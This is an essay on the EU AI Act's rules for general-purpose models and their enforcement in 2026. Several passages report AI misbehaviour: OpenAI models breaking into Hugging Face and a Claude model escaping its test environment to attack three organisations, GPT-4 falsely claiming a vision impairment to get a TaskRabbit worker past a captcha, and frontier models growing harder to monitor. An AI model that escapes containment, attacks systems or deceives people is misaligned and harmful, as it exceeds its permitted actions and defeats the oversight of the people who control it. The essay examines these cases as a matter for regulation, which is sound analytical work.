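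Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over this. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both happened in tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

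Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An anonymous Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

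Scannell's reading fits the definitions better. A model that breaks into a company's servers has affected the market, but nobody has made it available there. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its model to attack Hugging Face, so this limit on the exemption does not help the Commission.

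The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from development. Negotiators added the word "development" to the draft in December 2023. Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading seems fair if the company was preparing the escaped model for release, because an assessment of development that ignored everything before the sale would cover almost nothing. The argument is much weaker if the company never meant to release the model.

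Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, treats the problem as a structural gap, because the early legislators were thinking of a finished model. It points to Illinois, where a new law lists development among the activities that trigger regulation, although the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. A European equivalent would probably require amending the Act.

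### Security and defence

The exclusion for military AI, which came from the limits of the EU's powers, is broader in the final law than in the 2021 draft. The draft mentioned only military purposes. Article 2 now excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company.

The word "exclusively" still limits the exemption for military and national security use. A general-purpose model on public sale remains under Chapter V even if an army also uses it, but a system that a developer adapts for an intelligence agency and supplies to nobody else can fall outside the Act. Recital 110 names weapons development as a systemic risk, and states have the most money and expertise for developing weapons. The Act addresses the danger that the public might use a model for this purpose, but leaves governments responsible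 for their own use.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions agents among the products that companies build from general-purpose models. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the model's provider and the firm that builds the agent each have some of the duties.

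A software firm could build an office assistant on another company's model and let it read email, book travel and pay invoices. None of these uses is on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm would have few duties under the Act beyond making sure people know they are dealing with AI. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must consider what the model could do with tools, but the provider may not know which tools this firm has connected or how many copies of the assistant are running at once. Nobody has a clear duty to test the complete system for large-scale harm.

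Intended purpose also works poorly here. If the firm's customer tells the agent to "fill the vacancy in accounts", the agent may collect applications and rank them. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the firm did not intend it and the customer specified only the result. An authority could say that the customer had changed the system's purpose and become a provider, but that would be hard on a customer who never learned how the agent had done the job.

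Supervision follows the same division. The AI Office enforces the rules for AI systems when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others. The AI Office can therefore examine all of an agent sold by OpenAI, but if the small software firm sells a similar agent, the AI Office examines the model and a national authority examines the rest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, was considering agents as a subject for its work.

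### The last part came first

The Commission designed the high-risk rules first, and they are still the longest part of the law, but most of them do not yet apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, partly because the necessary standards were late. The length of the delay would have depended on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final amendment instead sets fixed dates, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The amendment became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

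| Part of the Act | In the 2021 draft | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | Yes | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their providers | No | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | Yes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
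| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added last, began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the rules for AI in recruitment, credit and policing. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The product safety tradition explains much of this reversal, because it leaves the technical details to standards. The standards bodies were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would have to supervise the rules. Chapter V depended on neither, because the Commission enforces it centrally and companies can follow the Code until there is a standard. The Code, a concession to France, Germany and Italy in 2023, thus helped the binding rules start on time.

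The delay hurts the people the Commission had most wanted to protect. If a biased program rejects a woman's job application in December 2026, she can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not yet on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had promised that, for the first year of Chapter V, it would work with companies that signed the Code and not punish them for incomplete compliance. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, access models for its own tests, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

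The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Scientific Panel can help with expertise. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was among the Cambridge researchers who told the Commission in 2020 that suppliers of multi-purpose components should have duties of their own.

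The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The 2021 draft gave the Commission no basis for asking OpenAI this question.

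In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is another idea from product law, and it suits some models better than others. The Commission can make a company switch off an online service, but it cannot retrieve a file of parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model from sale also would not stop its developer from running it internally.

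By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check the computing power and test results that companies report, since the most demanding duties depend largely on the companies' own statements.

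On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens these cases, the companies can argue that its powers begin only when a model goes on the market, and the Court of Justice may have to decide.

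## Was it a mistake to regulate uses rather than models?

Regulating uses was sensible for recruitment tools and credit scoring, and few critics of the 2021 draft wanted to abolish its list of high-risk uses. The critics objected that the draft contained little else. Most arguments for regulating uses are good reasons to have such a list, but weaker reasons to place no duties on the developer of a model like GPT-3.

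### One service, two settings

Microsoft illustrated the simplest argument for regulating uses in its comments on the AI Act. A restaurant might use a text analysis service to find praise in customer reviews, which can hardly hurt anyone. It might also use the same service to search CVs for keywords and draw up a shortlist, which could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Strict rules for the service itself would burden the harmless use as much as the risky one.

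In September 2022, ten trade associations led by BSA, which represents business software companies, asked the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. According to BSA (2022), including it would overturn the risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI". Tech Monitor quotes the associations as calling this a "fundamental departure from the original structure" of the Act.

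The associations were partly right about the proposals of that year. France wanted general-purpose systems to meet most of the requirements for high-risk AI, including training data suited to the people on whom a system would be used. Claire Boine and David Rolnick, who favoured strict rules for these systems, also thought developers could not do this. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, they compare AI with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use for drainage and reinforcement. A manufacturer can make fabric for roads to one European standard and fabric for dams to another. The developer of a general-purpose model would need different data and methods for each use from the start, and there are far too many uses for that.

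This is a good argument against applying the high-risk requirements to models, but it does not rule out other duties. Microsoft itself suggested moving the reference to technology suppliers from recital 60, which was not binding, into the main body of the law.

The setting also matters less than the restaurant example implies. Boine and Rolnick mention lawyers whose filings cited court cases that a chatbot had invented, and a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement. Neither case involved a use on the Commission's list, which covered AI that helps judges but not lawyers.

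### What a developer can know in advance

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law in Tartu, makes the most thorough academic case against the rules for models. He argues that developers cannot foresee, assess and reduce the concrete risks of a model that people can use for almost anything. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research. In autumn 2023 it led 15 associations in asking for rules on high-risk applications only, "and not on the underlying technology".

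Ebers cites Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of black Vikings and female popes. Ebers concludes that bias depends on context, since ethnic diversity is welcome in a picture of a modern office but wrong in one of a Viking ship. But the fault came from how Google had tuned Gemini, and Google was the company that could correct it.

A developer can know about some risks without knowing every use of its model. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* points out that over 60 per cent of websites are in English, so OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data favoured some languages. OpenAI could test for worse answers in other languages before it had any customers.

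Developers can test for dangerous abilities in the same way. Before GPT-4's release, a team led by the researcher Elizabeth Barnes tested how well it could make and carry out a plan. As part of the test, GPT-4 had to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help it past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode shows that testers can discover such behaviour before anyone has declared a use for the model, though one case in a guided test doesn't show how often a model would lie.

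Boine and Rolnick also describe a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons after researchers redirected it from finding medicines to finding poisons. Better training data would not have prevented that, because the danger came from what the model could do. The final Act is also weak here, because a specialist model like this one would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, and scientific research is not on the list of high-risk uses.

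### One flaw, many products

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute and other critics based their case for regulating models on harms that had already occurred. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) said that models had produced hate speech and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. Any product built on such a model can inherit these faults, and the researchers thought only changes to the model itself could deal with them.

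That claim is too strong, since a company can block outputs that look like phone numbers. But each company would have to build such filters without seeing the training data, while the developer could fix the problem once.

The think tank CEPS (2023) similarly argued that by placing the duties on the companies that adapt a model, the Act "risked missing tech giants and focusing on smaller European firms". Boine and Rolnick were concerned about schools, courts and emergency services, which would often be the ones using AI for high-risk purposes. They expected these bodies to break the law, avoid general-purpose models altogether, or try to adapt the models at a cost they could not afford.

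Placing every duty on the developer would not work either, because only the recruitment firm knows how its customers select staff. Mozilla (2022) wanted the law to divide responsibility between the developer and the company that adapts the model.

The industry's worry about cost was reasonable, at least for small developers. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, feared that the Parliament's rules would strengthen companies like OpenAI and Google, which could most easily afford to comply. It proposed full duties for "systemic" models and lighter ones for the rest, following the Digital Services Act, partly because a small firm with few customers will usually do less damage. That is true of a biased model, which does more harm the more people use it, but not of a model that can help someone make a weapon, since one customer may be enough.

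### Whether rules for models go out of date

Opponents of rules for models often appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that a law should address what a product does, not how it works. A law on discrimination in hiring can still apply when the software changes, while a law on models above a certain amount of training compute may become outdated. In October 2023, Google (2023) warned that thresholds chosen in such a young field might be poor measures of risk.

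Ebers gives three reasons to doubt the threshold of 10^25 operations. A model's risk also depends on its design, the quality of its training and its use. Some models below the threshold may be as risky as larger ones. Finally, Ebers writes that France and Germany successfully lobbied for a threshold that would keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

These are good reasons not to rely on the threshold alone. The Act does not, since it lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

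The list of uses can also go out of date. Ebers expects the Commission to struggle to keep it current, and finds that neither the Commission nor the later negotiators based it on much empirical evidence. He makes the same complaint about systemic risk, so many of the Act's rules on both uses and models would fail his standard of evidence.

The original draft was also less neutral about technology than its defenders suggest. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act "with some degree of autonomy", but in 2021 it defined AI as software that produces outputs for objectives set by people. Boine and Rolnick attribute the change to a few scandals, above all one over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found it was biased against black defendants. COMPAS is mainly a statistical formula with five or six variables.

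Boine and Rolnick argue that this kind of program led policymakers to three mistaken beliefs: that AI is dangerous only in sensitive settings, that it harms only individuals, and that the harm always comes from the data. As evidence, they point to 2,190 academic texts on COMPAS and bias from 2017 to 2020, and note that biased reoffending predictions are among the White Paper's few concrete examples. This evidence shows that the subject was prominent, but not that it determined the law's design. Officials had other reasons for that design, including the EU's long experience with product safety.

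### Present harms and distant ones

Some rights organisations fear that attention to speculative disasters will distract from the harm AI already does. AlgorithmWatch set out this view in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to making AGI the sole focus of policy and to treating AGI's arrival as inevitable.

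They mainly argue against a calculation popular among longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10^15 future lives. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then save 10^13 lives on average, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. By this calculation, no policy on biased recruitment software could do as much good. Loi and his co-authors reply that the probability of extinction is a guess collected from experts, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that human rights are not quantities to trade against hypothetical lives.

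This is a serious objection to using such calculations to set priorities. It has less force against a modest rule on catastrophic risk, because the case for such a rule does not depend on trillions of future people. Ordinary safety policy already justifies precautions against an unlikely accident that could kill a million people now alive. Regulators would still have to guess the probability, but they often have to do that with new technologies.

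The evidence that attention to distant risks displaces attention to present ones is weak. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, but they do not show that the money would otherwise have funded work on discrimination. The AI Act's rules on recruitment will apply later than its rules on general-purpose models, but mainly because the technical standards were late.

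The displacement argument is also not a reason to regulate only uses. Loi and colleagues write that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". In spring 2023 AlgorithmWatch had been much more dismissive of long-term danger. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, counted the possibility of AI getting out of control among "extremely unrealistic risks". But in the same statement, AlgorithmWatch demanded rules for general-purpose AI and endorsed the proposals of Gebru and colleagues, who based their case on present harms.

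The EU's early policy could therefore have covered general-purpose models without covering catastrophic risk, or the reverse. AlgorithmWatch wanted rules for models but rejected loss of control as a reason for them. In 2021, the British government took the long-term risk of AGI seriously but preferred to regulate uses. Even an official who dismissed talk of AI catastrophe as nonsense in April 2021 had good reasons to impose duties on OpenAI.

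Which models a law should cover depends partly on why it regulates them. Gebru and colleagues wanted a broad definition that included facial analysis and the statistical models that governments adapt to allocate welfare benefits. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, one of those colleagues, told NBC Washington that the original draft would not have covered many kinds of AI without a particular purpose, even before generative AI drew wide attention. The Commission's 2025 guidelines concentrate on large models that generate language, images or video. A facial analysis model sold to hundreds of companies could spread its bias through all their products and still fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Conversely, a law that addressed only bias and privacy would not require anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

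### Did the EU adapt successfully?

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) accepts that the Commission's draft had a gap, but argues that the EU found it early, closed it during the negotiations, and created institutions that can keep the rules current. When he wrote in July, the AI Office had more than 125 staff, the Scientific Panel had 60 independent experts, and nearly a thousand stakeholders had helped draft the Code of Practice, which can be changed without a new law.

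Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which criticised the draft in August 2021, and he helped to shape the provisions he praises. He concedes that critics may fairly ask whether the rules can rely so heavily on a voluntary code, and that the real test would be enforcement, which has so far consisted mainly of requests for information.

Uuk is right that work on general-purpose AI began before ChatGPT. But he counts Slovenia's text of November 2021 as the first step in the adaptation, although that text exempted general-purpose systems from the law. The Council was therefore less consistent than he suggests.

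Luck also played a part. Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, called it fortunate that ChatGPT came out while the Parliament was still working on its position. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal, told Global Views Monthly that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed" (TVBS News, *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*). He is probably right, though the Council had already agreed to impose some duties on developers. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the law might have imposed only those weaker duties on them.

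Mazzini is also the best-known critic of how the negotiators wrote the new rules. He considers the final law hasty and careless, and told the magazine that some provisions made him wonder "How can this possibly be reasonable?" Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises his interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ, in which he blamed "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT's release. He told Spence that the Parliament and the Council had kept adding obligations instead of refining the law. Mazzini has a stake in this too, since the additions changed his design.

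Other evidence supports part of his complaint. The final agreement took 36 hours to negotiate, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament had defined foundation models and general-purpose systems separately. Less than two weeks before the deal, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by technology associations, complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The final Act defines general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems separately. Gstrein and his co-authors think the definition of a system still needs interpretation but is very flexible.

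Ebers criticises the rule that developers must give information about a model to any company that "intends" to build on it, because a competitor could easily pretend to have that intention. He also objects that the duty to have a copyright policy has nothing to do with safety, health or fundamental rights. This second objection is less convincing, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property.

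The Commission's impact assessment had compared only rules for applications, so it gave negotiators no estimate of what duties for models would cost. But a separate law would have taken longer. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace a law on models proposed in early 2023 would have entered into force in 2026. Amending the draft led to some badly written provisions, but it gave the EU binding duties for developers in August 2025.

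### What the Commission could have written in April 2021

A fair judgment of the original draft depends on what the Commission could have added given what it knew at the time. It could have made four changes, which would have addressed different problems.

| Change to the draft | GPT-3's prejudice against Muslims | A small firm's lack of information about GPT-3 | A model that can help make a poison |
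|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on suppliers of pre-trained models to inform customers | Disclosed if already known | Solved in large part | Missed |
| Article 7 without the limit to eight areas | Covered if the Commission lists such systems | Covered if the Commission lists such systems | Covered if the Commission lists such systems |
| Review clause for general-purpose models | Left to a later law | Left to a later law | Left to a later law |
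| Duty on developers of the largest models to assess risks | Covered | Covered if developers must share the results | Covered if the duty includes misuse |

The duty to inform customers would have been the easiest to write, because the Commission had already named these suppliers in recital 60 and could have used EU chemicals law as a template. Its omission is also the hardest to defend, because a recruitment firm could not meet the draft's requirements without OpenAI's help if it was using OpenAI's model.

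A wider Article 7, which the Cambridge and Valencia researchers requested in 2021, would have let the Commission respond to new dangers without a new law. It would have worked well for specialist software, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, but less well for GPT-3. Listed systems had to meet the high-risk requirements, which Boine and Rolnick showed were a poor fit for a model without a purpose. The Commission's power also had a constitutional limit. Mazzini explains in IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the legislature must decide the essential elements of an EU law itself. A power to add any use of AI in any field might have gone too far, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have had to name the new areas or set strict criteria.

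A review clause would have been easy to add. The Commission could have promised to report on general-purpose models within a year of the law's entry into force, instead of waiting five years for the first general report. But a report would not have bound companies, and any law that followed would have taken years more, so the amendments of 2022 and 2023 were faster.

The duty to assess risks would have achieved the most and been the hardest to write. The Commission could have based it on its own proposal for the Digital Services Act, but it would have needed a way to decide which models were large enough to be covered. It also could not have prescribed good tests, since even in 2023 Gebru and colleagues wrote that there were very few agreed ways to evaluate language models. The Commission could still have required developers to look for foreseeable harm and misuse, record what they found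 and report serious incidents, and left the methods to later standards. Officials would not have needed to believe in AGI to propose this. A duty to test for loss of control would have been much harder to justify in 2021, when GPT-3 could not carry out long plans and hardly anyone had asked for such a rule.

None of these changes would have bound OpenAI in 2021, since the draft still had to pass and would not apply until two years after that. They would mainly have given negotiators more time to improve the text. Spain first proposed a compute threshold to the other governments on 17 October 2023, and negotiators settled the matter less than eight weeks later. If the Commission had included even a rough duty for large models in April 2021, negotiators would have had more than two and a half years to argue about which models it should cover.
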